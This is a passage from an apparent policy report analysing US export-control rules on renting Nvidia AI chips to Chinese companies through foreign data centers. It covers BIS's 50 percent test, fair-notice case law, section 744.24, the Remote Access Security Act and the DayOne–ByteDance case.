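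Rental may still have slowed efforts to adapt Chinese software to Huawei's chips, since developers with access to Nvidia's had less need to do so. But DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model on Huawei hardware. If that succeeds, the dependence on Nvidia that supporters of rental wanted to preserve will weaken, and the threat to cut off access will give the US less leverage.

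## When a rental counts as supplying chips for a Chinese company

In November 2026, BIS told companies that some of these rental arrangements had broken the rules since 2023. It argued that suppliers had needed a license to deliver chips to a data center if a Chinese company was going to use most of the center's computing power, because those chips were "for" that company. It did not claim that renting out the computing power had itself required a license. If BIS is right, suppliers that equipped data centers for Chinese tenants could face penalties for sales they thought were lawful.

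### How BIS reads the 2023 rule

The headquarters test in Section 744.23(a)(3) requires a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS explained how it interprets "for an entity" in the preamble to the remote access rule. A preamble is the introduction an agency publishes with a rule, and it is not part of the regulations.

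In a passage quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS wrote that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments in which the Chinese company is the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) or the end user. It also covers shipments "on behalf of" such a company. BIS gave two examples. In the first, the Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, even if someone else received them. In the second, the Chinese company was the data center's "exclusive or primary" remote user, which BIS defined as one using more than half of the computing power.

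Because the 50 percent test measures a share, it can apply to very small data centers. A data center with 200 H100s that rents 120 of them to a Shanghai startup meets the test, even though the rented chips provide only about 1.9 million aggregate TPP, less than a sixth of the threshold in the new section 744.24. A data center with 10,000 H100s that rents 3,000 to the same startup does not meet it, even though the startup gets 25 times as much computing power.

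BIS did not explain how to calculate the 50 percent share. "The data center" could mean one building, a campus or all the capacity an operator runs as a single system. Suppose a Japanese operator with 3,000 chips adds 1,000 more for a single Chinese tenant. The tenant has exclusive use of every new chip but only 25 percent of the data center, so BIS's example would not cover the delivery. The example also would not cover two unrelated Chinese tenants with 40 percent each, if BIS counts each company separately, as its phrase "an entity of concern" suggests. But the rule might still apply in both cases, because BIS offered the 50 percent test only as an example of what "for" covers.

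BIS gives "for" an even broader meaning in section 744.24, where, according to Holland & Knight, it also covers computing power provided to a customer outside China that trains AI models for a Chinese company. BIS has not said whether "for" was equally broad in the 2023 rule. If it was, servers that an American AI developer rented in Japan to fulfill a Chinese client's contract could have needed a license too.

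### The case for BIS's reading

BIS has a reasonable argument based on the ordinary meaning of "for." When a garage orders a part for a customer's car, the part is for the customer even though the garage pays for it and takes delivery. Chips that a data center orders to fulfill a Chinese tenant's lease are for the tenant in much the same sense. Most people would find it natural to say that Indosat bought its Blackwell servers for INF Tech, since it had lined up INF Tech as a tenant before ordering them.

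BIS's wording in 2023 also supports the view that a rental can count as supplying chips for a Chinese company. That October, it revised the direct product rule to cover chips going "to or for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). If "for" meant only delivery to the Chinese company, "to" would have been enough. A supplier could reply that "for" was meant to cover purchasing agents, who buy goods on a company's behalf and then hand them over, whereas a data center keeps the chips.

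The purpose of the 2023 rule gives limited support for counting a rental as supplying chips for a Chinese company. Mondaq describes the aim as preventing Chinese firms from getting controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches, and an independent data center is neither. BIS can instead cite the chip rules' broader aim of limiting the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, since a developer can train the same model on 10,000 rented chips as on 10,000 it owns.

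BIS's reading is therefore most convincing when a Chinese company pays for the chips or commits to using them before the data center orders them. It is much less convincing for an ordinary cloud service, whose operator might buy chips for general use and find a year later that one Chinese customer was renting 51 percent of the capacity. That share doesn't show that the chips were meant for that customer when the supplier shipped them.

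### Signs that BIS once read the rule more narrowly

BIS now relies on the delivery of the hardware, not on the computing service, so its position does not directly contradict the 2009 opinion that computing services are outside the EAR. But BIS apparently did not tell cloud companies in 2023 that supplying the hardware for the same service could now need a license.

BIS's guidance of May 2025 is harder to reconcile with the new reading. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS treated AI training for Chinese companies in rented data centers only as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. If a supplier already needed a license whenever a Chinese company was the main user, its suspicions about weapons would have made no difference in those cases. BIS could answer that the guidance also covered smaller tenants, for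 whom the red flag still mattered. Even so, BIS did not mention the 50 percent test in the guidance, which was an obvious place to do so.

In January 2026, BIS regulated remote users explicitly. Its rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to list certain "remote end users". The passage quoted from the 2023 rule does not mention remote users or a percentage.

BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, also suggests that it saw a gap in its powers. When the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. BIS has apparently never brought a public case based on the 50 percent test.

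Some law firms still described the earlier position this way after BIS published its new reading. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies had been able to rent capacity abroad, and Jones Day describes the November rule as addressing a gap.

Three law firms address the legal question more directly. Sheppard is the most critical. In an article carried by The National Law Review, it notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover computing power delivered as a service, and it accuses BIS of using a trick to make a new prohibition retroactive. The firm left its full argument about retroactivity to a second part of the article. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale describes the law on access through third countries as having been "less settled" than the law on sales, which implies that the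 rentals were not clearly lawful either.

These firms advise the suppliers and data centers that would benefit from a narrow reading, but much of the evidence comes from BIS's own conduct. A careful supplier in 2024 might have worried about a cluster built to order for one Chinese company, but it could hardly have worked out that the legal threshold was 50 percent of a data center's computing power.

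### Fair notice and past shipments

BIS presents its reading as an explanation of existing law. Federal agencies generally cannot make rules that apply to past conduct unless Congress has clearly allowed it, as the Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). But an agency that only explains an existing rule avoids this restriction, at least in form.

But even if BIS is reading the rule correctly, it may not be able to impose a penalty. Constitutional due process requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law forbids before punishing them. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of its rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but threw out the company's fine, because neither the rule nor the agency's public statements had made that interpretation clear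 beforehand. A court could likewise agree with BIS about the word "for" and still bar it from penalizing a shipment from 2024.

*Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012) is an even closer parallel. For decades, drug companies had treated their sales representatives as exempt from overtime pay, and the Labor Department had never objected. When the department later argued that the practice was illegal, the Supreme Court refused to defer to it. The Court thought the department had more likely seen nothing wrong with the practice than overlooked violations by an entire industry. BIS stayed silent for only three years, but unlike the Labor Department, it had also published an opinion that the industry took as permission.

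Courts may also give BIS's reading less weight because of how the rule came about. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), they defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the interpretation reflects the agency's fair and considered judgment. WilmerHale reports that BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. A company contesting a penalty could argue that the new reading was not BIS's considered judgment.

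BIS faces another difficulty with the most powerful chips delivered between January 2025 and November 2026, when they came under the worldwide requirement in section 742.6 instead of section 744.23(a)(3). BIS promised in May 2025 not to enforce that requirement. A year later, it said the promise had never covered chips for Chinese-headquartered companies, but it did not mention rentals.

To penalize a supplier that sent B200s to a Malaysian-owned data center in late 2025, BIS would have to show both that "for" includes a data center's main tenant and that the supplier should have understood this at the time as an unstated exception to BIS's promise. As of January 2025, Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Blackwell chips in quantity, so this problem probably affects most of the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies rent. BIS has a stronger case over H100s delivered in 2024, when the words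 "for an entity" applied to them.

A supplier's belief that a rental was legal would not necessarily protect it. "Knowledge" in section 744.23 means knowledge of the facts, so a supplier that knew ByteDance would be the main tenant had that knowledge even if its lawyers had approved the sale. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, which would be very hard to prove against a company that had followed the usual understanding of the law. Civil penalties do not require willfulness and can reach twice the value of the transaction. For a $100 million order, about what Indosat paid, the maximum would be about $200 million. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so it has until late 2028 to act on shipments made in late 2023.

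### The choice about disclosure

In the same passage of the preamble, BIS wrote that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". A company that reports its own violation can usually expect a lighter penalty, but it also gives BIS a detailed account of conduct that the company may believe was lawful.

Not reporting a possible violation has also become riskier. According to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies*, since September 2024 BIS has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose an apparent "significant" violation as an aggravating factor, which can increase the penalty. This policy could affect a supplier that reads the preamble, reviews its past sales and decides not to report them, though whether the violation was "apparent" would depend on the disputed reading. A company could try to protect itself by reporting the facts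 while arguing that it broke no rule.

If chips were delivered to a data center without a required license, the ban on knowingly using or servicing illegally exported chips may prevent the operator from running or repairing them. BIS's assurance to "bona fide operators" in May 2026 may not help, because BIS gave it in guidance on Chinese-owned buyers. But as Mondaq explains, anyone may notify BIS of a violation and ask for authorization to deal with the items involved, even without making a self-disclosure. A Malaysian data center operator could therefore ask for permission to keep its servers running without waiting for the American supplier to disclose the violation.

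### Whether the 2018 Act covers remote access

BIS can enforce its reading only if Congress has given it the power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, whether by Americans or foreigners. It separately covers US persons' activities related to particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. A Malaysian company that rents computing power to a Chinese retailer is not a US person, and the service transfers no item to the retailer. BIS therefore has to base its authority on what happens to the hardware.

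| What BIS would be controlling | Example | Authority under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery of chips for a known use | A US company ships servers to a Norwegian data center that has leased most of its capacity to a Chinese AI developer | Strong: the shipment is an export, and BIS has long restricted exports according to their end use |
| A new use for installed chips | The Norwegian data center replaces a local tenant with the Chinese developer | Arguable: no chip moves, so BIS has to treat the new tenant as a change of end user or end use |
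| The rental itself | The Norwegian data center goes on serving a Chinese tenant as before | Weak: nobody ships anything, and neither the user nor the use changes |

BIS has a fairly strong legal basis for applying the 50 percent test to a delivery. The license covers the chips, and the tenant matters only as evidence of how they will be used. BIS likewise restricts exports for nuclear and missile projects without claiming to regulate the projects themselves.

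A change of tenant is harder to classify. BIS can argue that its power over deliveries would mean little if a data center could accept chips for a hospital and switch them to a Chinese AI developer a week later. The operator could reply that the end use never changed, because the chips were always providing computing power to paying customers. If every new customer counted as a new end user, a large cloud company would make thousands of regulated transfers a day. BIS avoids this by counting only very large or dominant Chinese users, but Congress did not put either threshold in the Act.

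WilmerHale's doubts are mainly about BIS regulating the service. The firm writes that the November rule appears to extend BIS's authority to foreign companies that provide remote access, and that it is unclear whether the Act supports every part of the rule. For example, it notes that BIS requires some data centers to get a license to continue existing services but does not identify what prohibition they would violate by continuing without one.

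The distinction between hardware and service also leaves out data centers in the United States. A Chinese developer can rent an entire cluster in Virginia without anyone exporting a chip, so BIS has no export on which to base a license requirement, and the 50 percent test would not apply. The developer gets the same computing power as it would from a cluster in Norway, though US authorities would find the Virginia cluster easier to monitor.

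### How a dispute could reach a court

Companies can challenge most federal rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside rules that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's authority. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export controls from those provisions and from the usual requirement that agencies invite public comments before issuing a rule.

This leaves only a narrow claim that BIS has plainly exceeded its legal powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made such a claim after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear violation of the 2018 Act. Under that standard, a lawsuit against the 50 percent test would probably fail, because treating a delivery as "for" the main tenant is at least a possible reading of the rule. A challenge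 to a license requirement for continuing an existing rental would have a better chance.

Companies can also raise a constitutional claim, such as a lack of fair notice, most naturally after BIS has proposed a penalty and the company can contest the charge at an agency hearing. Few companies are likely to reach a hearing, because a supplier that depends on BIS for other licenses has good reason to settle, as Applied Materials did for $252 million. BIS's reading could therefore shape the market for years without any court ruling on it.

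Companies can also ask BIS to change its position by commenting on the November rule until January 19, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to consider raising their concerns. BIS could resolve much of the dispute by writing the 50 percent test into the regulations and applying it only to future shipments.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question of authority more directly by passing the House's *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the activities covered by the 2018 Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item that is under US jurisdiction and in a different location from the user. The definition covers only uses that the Secretary of Commerce determines could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign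 policy.

BIS could then require licenses for the service itself and penalize both companies that provide unauthorized access and those that use it. It would no longer have to argue that a new tenant counts as a transfer of the chips. A Chinese developer using servers in Virginia would also be covered, because the definition depends on where the user is relative to the machine and does not require an export.

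The bill is also not limited to China or to AI chips, and it sets no minimum amount of computing power. It covers negligent access as well as deliberate access, although it would not make criminal convictions easier to obtain. But it would not ban any rental by itself. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would authorize the government to extend existing controls to remote access, so BIS would still have to write the rules. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, the planned method and the effect on the US economy, but would not need their approval.

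The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate version also has support from both parties, including from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden. But the Senate sent the House bill to its banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. The bill had not become law as of mid-November, according to WilmerHale. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

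The stalled bill is limited evidence of what the 2018 Act means, because courts give little weight to Congress's failure to pass a bill. Members may oppose it, run out of time or think the agency already has the power. The bill is more useful to companies arguing that they lacked fair notice. In January 2026, 369 House members voted to give BIS a power it had asked for, so a supplier could reasonably have concluded that BIS did not yet have it.

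Congress may act through other legislation first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report a push by members of both parties to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have both supported including them. The roundup names four bills as sources for the text. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of them, but the AI OVERWATCH Act is, and its latest version would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. That ban would go further than BIS's November rule, which still lets a Chinese company rent such chips if the supplier gets a license or the amount of computing power is small enough.

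## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

Section 744.24 of the EAR, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply controlled chips to a data center outside the United States if the supplier has knowledge that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies that meet the headquarters test. It covers large Chinese customers whatever share of a data center they use, while BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule covers data centers whose main user is a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In the title, "super intelligence" means AI, which the US government has renamed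 by executive order.

### What section 744.24 covers

The requirement applies to chips and servers under 3A090 and 4A090 and to related software and technology. It also covers products that contain controlled chips but fall under other entries, such as servers with strong encryption. BIS left out high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, when a supplier ships it separately.

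The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies get from the data center, not to the size of the delivery. Under the wording quoted by the National Law Review, an item needs a license if it is going to a data center that "is providing or will provide" access above the threshold. If a Norwegian data center already rented 800 H100s to a Shanghai company and ordered one more server for a local hospital, the supplier would need a license for the hospital's server.

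It takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold, but the National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s, both newer Nvidia chips, would be enough. Nvidia sells both in racks of 72, so five racks of B200s or four of B300s would cross it. The Indonesian cluster that INF Tech rented, with 2,304 Blackwell chips, would be at almost seven times the threshold if the chips were B200s.

The new threshold is low by BIS's earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers of more than 10 megawatts. Crossing the new threshold takes 95 standard H100 servers, which draw at most about 1 megawatt, not counting cooling.

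TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work, so the length of a rental does not affect the calculation. Read literally, the threshold applies equally to a company that uses 800 H100s for a weekend and one that leases them for five years. A cloud company that rents by the hour would therefore have to watch its Chinese customers' peak use, not just their average.

BIS also counts the combined capacity of "linked data centers". Legal 500 quotes the definition, which covers sites connected by networks that allow them to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The sites don't need a dedicated cable between them. If a cloud company runs its Tokyo and Frankfurt sites as one system, a Chinese customer with 300 H100s in Tokyo and 500 in Frankfurt crosses the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers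 that serve Chinese companies from the rest.

The words "to or for" extend the requirement to some customers that are not Chinese. BIS gives three cases in the preamble: the customer trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to a Chinese company. The first two cases prevent a Chinese developer from hiring a Singapore company to rent the chips and do the training.

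The third case could cover much more. Suppose a French developer trains a model on 10,000 rented chips in Norway, then licenses it to a Chinese carmaker. The Norwegian data center would be serving a customer that provides a model to a Chinese company, even though the carmaker had no part in the training. It is unclear whether BIS would count all 10,000 chips or only those that run the model for the carmaker.

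### Counting several Chinese customers

The rule leaves some doubt about whether an operator must add together the chips that unrelated Chinese customers rent. The wording mostly suggests that it must, since the threshold applies to access for "companies", plural. WilmerHale also describes BIS as counting the access that covered companies receive, without treating each one separately. But one passage of the preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule does not clearly resolve the question. Katten advises operators to track computing power "per customer group", which would combine a parent with its subsidiaries but not with its competitors.

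The rule's purpose also leaves unclear whether to count unrelated companies' chips together. Twenty unrelated companies with 40 chips each are unlikely to train a large model together, so there is less reason to restrict them. But if BIS counted each company separately, a developer could split its order among several friendly companies with no common parent.

The answer matters most to large cloud companies with linked sites. Hundreds of Chinese customers could together use more than 758 H100s even if none of them rented more than a dozen. An operator that wants to avoid a violation should add up the chips used by all of these customers.

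The table compares the new threshold with the 50 percent test that BIS derives from the 2023 rule. It assumes that one Chinese company rents all the chips in the second column.

| H100s at the site | H100s rented to the Chinese company | Aggregate TPP rented | Share of the site | Above the new threshold? | Meets the 50 percent test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 40 percent | Yes | No |
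| 500 | 300 | 4.7 million | 60 percent | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 19.0 million | 60 percent | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 25 percent | No | No |

If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 chips at the first site, they would exceed the new threshold only if BIS adds their use together. At the second site, the operator could avoid the 50 percent test by adding 200 chips for other customers, which would reduce the Chinese company's share to about 43 percent. Adding those chips would not bring the site below the new threshold, which depends on the amount the Chinese company uses.

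BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, while chips that a Chinese company will own abroad still face a presumption of denial. A Beijing company that wants its own B200s in Tokyo can therefore expect a refusal, but a Japanese cloud company that wants to buy the same chips and rent a fifth of them to the Beijing company has a chance of approval. That chance is hard to estimate because, as ChinaTalk notes, BIS has not listed the factors it will consider.

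### What suppliers must learn about their customers' customers

A supplier violates section 744.24 only if it has knowledge of the restricted use when it ships the chips. BIS expects a supplier that claims to lack this knowledge to have investigated. Under Note 3 to the rule, the supplier should obtain information about how the data center screens its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The screening should cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers.

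For example, a server maker that sells to a Finnish data center has to find out how the data center checks its tenants. If a tenant is a cloud company that rents the chips to others, the data center may have to ask about that company's customers too.

BIS treats a data center's refusal to discuss its customers, or its inability to provide enough information about them, as a red flag that "presumptively provides" the supplier with knowledge. This applies even when the data center refuses for an ordinary reason, such as a confidentiality clause. The supplier must resolve the red flag before it ships, perhaps by persuading the data center to let an independent auditor inspect its customer records or by getting the tenants' permission to disclose them.

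Without this presumption, suppliers would have a reason to ask as little as possible, because BIS would have to show that a supplier had willfully avoided the facts. Under Note 3, BIS can point to the data center's failure to answer, and the supplier has to explain why it shipped anyway.

The presumption does not help much when a tenant or data center operator lies. If a tenant uses a Singapore company to hide its Chinese parent, or the operator gives the supplier a plausible but false list of customers, the supplier may have no red flag to resolve. It would then probably lack knowledge that the data center was serving a Chinese company.

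Suppliers that ship without a license also have to warn the recipient in writing that it will need BIS's authorization if it later puts the chips to a restricted use. Katten recommends that data centers also use their contracts to prohibit restricted use and resale, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend and remove tenants. It also advises lenders to examine these risks, because a data center that loses its largest tenant may be unable to repay its debts.

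A supplier cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips into a foreign-made server. BIS does not let reexporters use the usual exemption for foreign goods with little US content if anyone in the supply chain knows that the data center will put the chips to a restricted use.

### New uses for chips already in place

A data center operator can need a license without buying anything. Suppose the Norwegian operator has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them, about 11.1 million aggregate TPP, to a Shanghai company. Renting the company another 100 would raise the total to about 12.7 million. BIS treats the switch to a restricted use as a transfer (in-country), so the operator would need a license before providing the extra capacity, even though no chip would move.

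The original supplier is not liable for a change it did not know about when it shipped. But once it learns that the data center serves the Shanghai company on this scale, it needs a license for any further deliveries.

It is less clear what happens if a customer's ownership changes and the operator does nothing. For example, a Beijing company might buy a Singapore startup that already rents 800 H100s in Norway. The startup would keep using the same chips for the same work, but it would now have a Chinese parent. BIS could argue that the data center was now serving a restricted user, and the operator could reply that it had transferred nothing. An operator that screened its tenants only when they signed their leases might not know about the acquisition.

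BIS gave data centers that already served Chinese companies 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by that date is not enough. The provision applies to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term BIS does not define in the provision. A&O Shearman and WilmerHale think it probably means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

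Operators that continue without a license "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest for a company that plans to expand, because it will need more American chips. An operator that has all the chips it wants might serve out an existing lease, especially since lawyers doubt that BIS can regulate a rental that continues unchanged. It would still take a large risk, because it might be unable to replace its chips when they become obsolete.

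BIS separately allows suppliers to complete shipments under the old rules if the chips were already in transit on November 19 and arrive within 30 days, by December 19.

### Malaysia, four other countries and the UAE

BIS also introduced a license requirement for controlled chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It applies regardless of the amount of computing power or who will use the chips. For example, a supplier needs a license to send a single H100 to a Malaysian hospital, and a company in Singapore needs one to sell a used server with controlled chips to another company there.

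The requirement makes up for a weakness in section 744.24, which is that a supplier may be unable to discover that a Malaysian data center has a hidden Chinese tenant or plans to smuggle the chips into China. Requiring a license for every delivery lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips arrive. When reviewing an application, BIS considers the effect on US national security, the destination country's export controls, and how well that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

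Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but the supplier must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review says the report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the model, TPP and quantity of the chips. A supplier that shipped servers to Oracle in Indonesia on November 30 would have had to report the shipment by the next day.

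This gives American cloud companies an advantage. A supplier delivering chips to Amazon's data center in Malaysia only has to report the delivery, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to approve a license. However, section 744.24 has no exception for American operators, so the supplier needs a license if Amazon rents more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP in Malaysia to a Chinese company.

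The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is not one of the five countries. A separate July 2026 rule, which eased controls on exports to the UAE, determines when chips sent there need a license. Holland & Knight reports an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved parties. BIS reviews license applications for the UAE under a presumption of approval, so a buyer there is in a better position than one in Singapore.

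The table shows the country-based requirements for a locally owned data center that has no Chinese customers and wants to buy H100 servers.

| Location | License needed because of the country? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | No | None |
| Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| UAE | Yes, unless all parties are preapproved | Presumption of approval |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |

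Section 744.24 applies in all four countries if the data center takes on a large Chinese customer.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the original five. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States or lose their favorable treatment under US export controls. Without these powers, operators could avoid the rule by moving to another country that did not require a license.

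### American data centers and small rentals

Section 744.24 does not cover computing power that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips. The National Law Review notes that BIS refers to the "foreign data center" and to data centers outside the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this but asks whether Chinese developers will start renting large numbers of chips in Virginia in the meantime.

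American authorities can obtain these data centers' records through a court, but the rule does not require the data centers to tell BIS who rents their chips. It is also unclear whether capacity in Virginia counts toward the threshold if the operator links it to a site abroad.

A Chinese company can also rent 757 H100s without crossing the threshold, and could repeat this at several independent data centers, because BIS adds sites together only if they are linked. Ten such rentals would provide 7,570 H100s. The company would struggle to train one very large model across ten separate operators, but could easily use the chips for inference, since each server or small group of servers can answer customers' requests on its own.

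Even a single rental below the threshold can support serious AI development. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At the same speed, 757 H100s would do that much work in about five months. Today's leading models, however, need far more computing power than V3.

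BIS can restrict some smaller rentals. The 50 percent test covers a small data center that mainly serves one Chinese company, and the country requirement covers new chips in the five high-risk countries. BIS can also notify a supplier that it needs a license for specified customers or destinations. A 700-chip rental at a large data center in Japan would normally avoid these controls unless BIS sent the supplier such a notice.

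### The recommender exclusion and DayOne

BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems" from section 744.24 because it said they do not pose the same threat to national security. Online shops use these systems to suggest products, and social media companies use them to choose which posts or videos users see next. To qualify for the exclusion, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

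The supplier must send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a report that identifies the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier has carried out. Katten warns that the rule appears to contradict itself. The regulation excludes recommender systems, but according to a passage in the preamble, data centers may continue serving them for 90 days and then need a license. The regulation would normally prevail over its preamble. BIS has posted instructions on its website for claiming exclusions under the rule.

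The main difficulty is that the exclusion depends on what the customer does with the chips. The same H100 can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. The data center's operator can measure how heavily the chip is used but may not be able to tell what kind of model it is running without looking at the customer's software.

DayOne, the Singapore company that runs the largest data center site in Johor, is the most important test of the exclusion. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) reports from the company's US listing documents that a customer with a leading short-video platform provided 69.4 percent of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2 percent in the first half of 2026. The documents do not name the customer, but The Information has identified it as ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

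According to *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026), ByteDance had reserved 838 megawatts at DayOne sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland by September 2026 for its video and online shopping businesses. Both businesses use recommender systems, so some of this capacity could qualify. But ByteDance also develops AI models that generate text and video, and "video business" could refer to either recommending videos or developing those models.

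Even a small amount of misreported use would matter. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 838 megawatts could power roughly 650,000 H100s if ByteDance used all of it for those servers. Just over 0.1 percent of those chips would exceed the threshold. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that the exclusion could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if BIS applied it broadly.

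BIS will also have to decide how to treat mixed use. Suppose ByteDance rents 10,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for generating video at the same data center. If BIS ignores the 10,000, the remaining 500 provide about 7.9 million aggregate TPP, below the threshold. If any other use disqualifies the whole rental from the exclusion, ByteDance is far above the threshold. Katten describes the exclusion as covering computing power used exclusively for recommendations, which suggests that BIS would ignore the 10,000. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data center provides computing power only for recommendations, which could disqualify the whole rental.

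The exclusion may help DayOne less than its reliance on ByteDance suggests. DayOne mostly offers co-location, so its customers install their own servers. If ByteDance owns the servers, their supplier is still subject to the headquarters test, despite the exclusion from section 744.24. If a Malaysian cloud company owns the servers and rents them to ByteDance, the supplier still needs a license for new chips because the chips are going to Malaysia.

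The exclusion would be most useful if an American company such as Oracle owned the chips. Oracle, DayOne's second-largest customer, is exempt from the new country requirement. It could supply ByteDance's recommender systems in Johor without a license, as long as BIS did not treat ByteDance as the data center's main user under the 2023 rule. In Finland, where there is no country requirement, a European cloud company could do the same. The exclusion could also let operators keep serving recommender systems with chips they already have.

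DayOne's duties are uncertain because a company that rents out a building may never possess the chips inside it. WilmerHale describes the requirement as applying to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, which suggests that it applies to DayOne's tenants. But suppliers that deliver chips to a DayOne building have to find out who will use them, so DayOne may still have to answer questions about its tenants and their customers.

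### Reactions in Asia

Investors expected the rule to hurt Southeast Asian data centers. On November 17, the day after BIS released it, shares in the Malaysian data center builders MN Holdings and Critical Holdings fell nearly 20 percent, according to The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026). Alibaba's shares fell 5 percent and Tencent's fell 3 percent. Shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7 percent, probably because investors thought Chinese companies would buy more chips at home.

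Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told The Standard that the rule would create a severe short-term shortage of computing power for Chinese technology companies but encourage them to build their own alternatives in the long term. He also said that much of the regulatory burden had moved from hardware makers to cloud companies and their customers.

Two Singapore government ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule*. The telecom company Singtel expected little effect because its AI computing service mainly serves public agencies and researchers in Singapore. Singtel still needs a license to add chips, even though it does not rent them to Chinese companies. It said it would work with the government to get one.

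Malaysia began tightening its own oversight before BIS released the rule. Its trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This information could help Malaysian companies apply for licenses, since BIS considers how well a country cooperates on enforcement.

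DayOne has paused its plan to raise up to $5 billion through a US share listing. The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans* attributes the pause mainly to doubts about the high valuations of AI and data center companies, with the new rule as an added risk. Other data center companies had already delayed their listings in October, so the rule was probably not the main cause.

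DayOne also told its lenders that within 90 days it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company that rented 18 megawatts of capacity from it, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. BIS had just put Speedmatrix on the Entity List along with its owner, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China.

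## Megaspeed and other disputed arrangements

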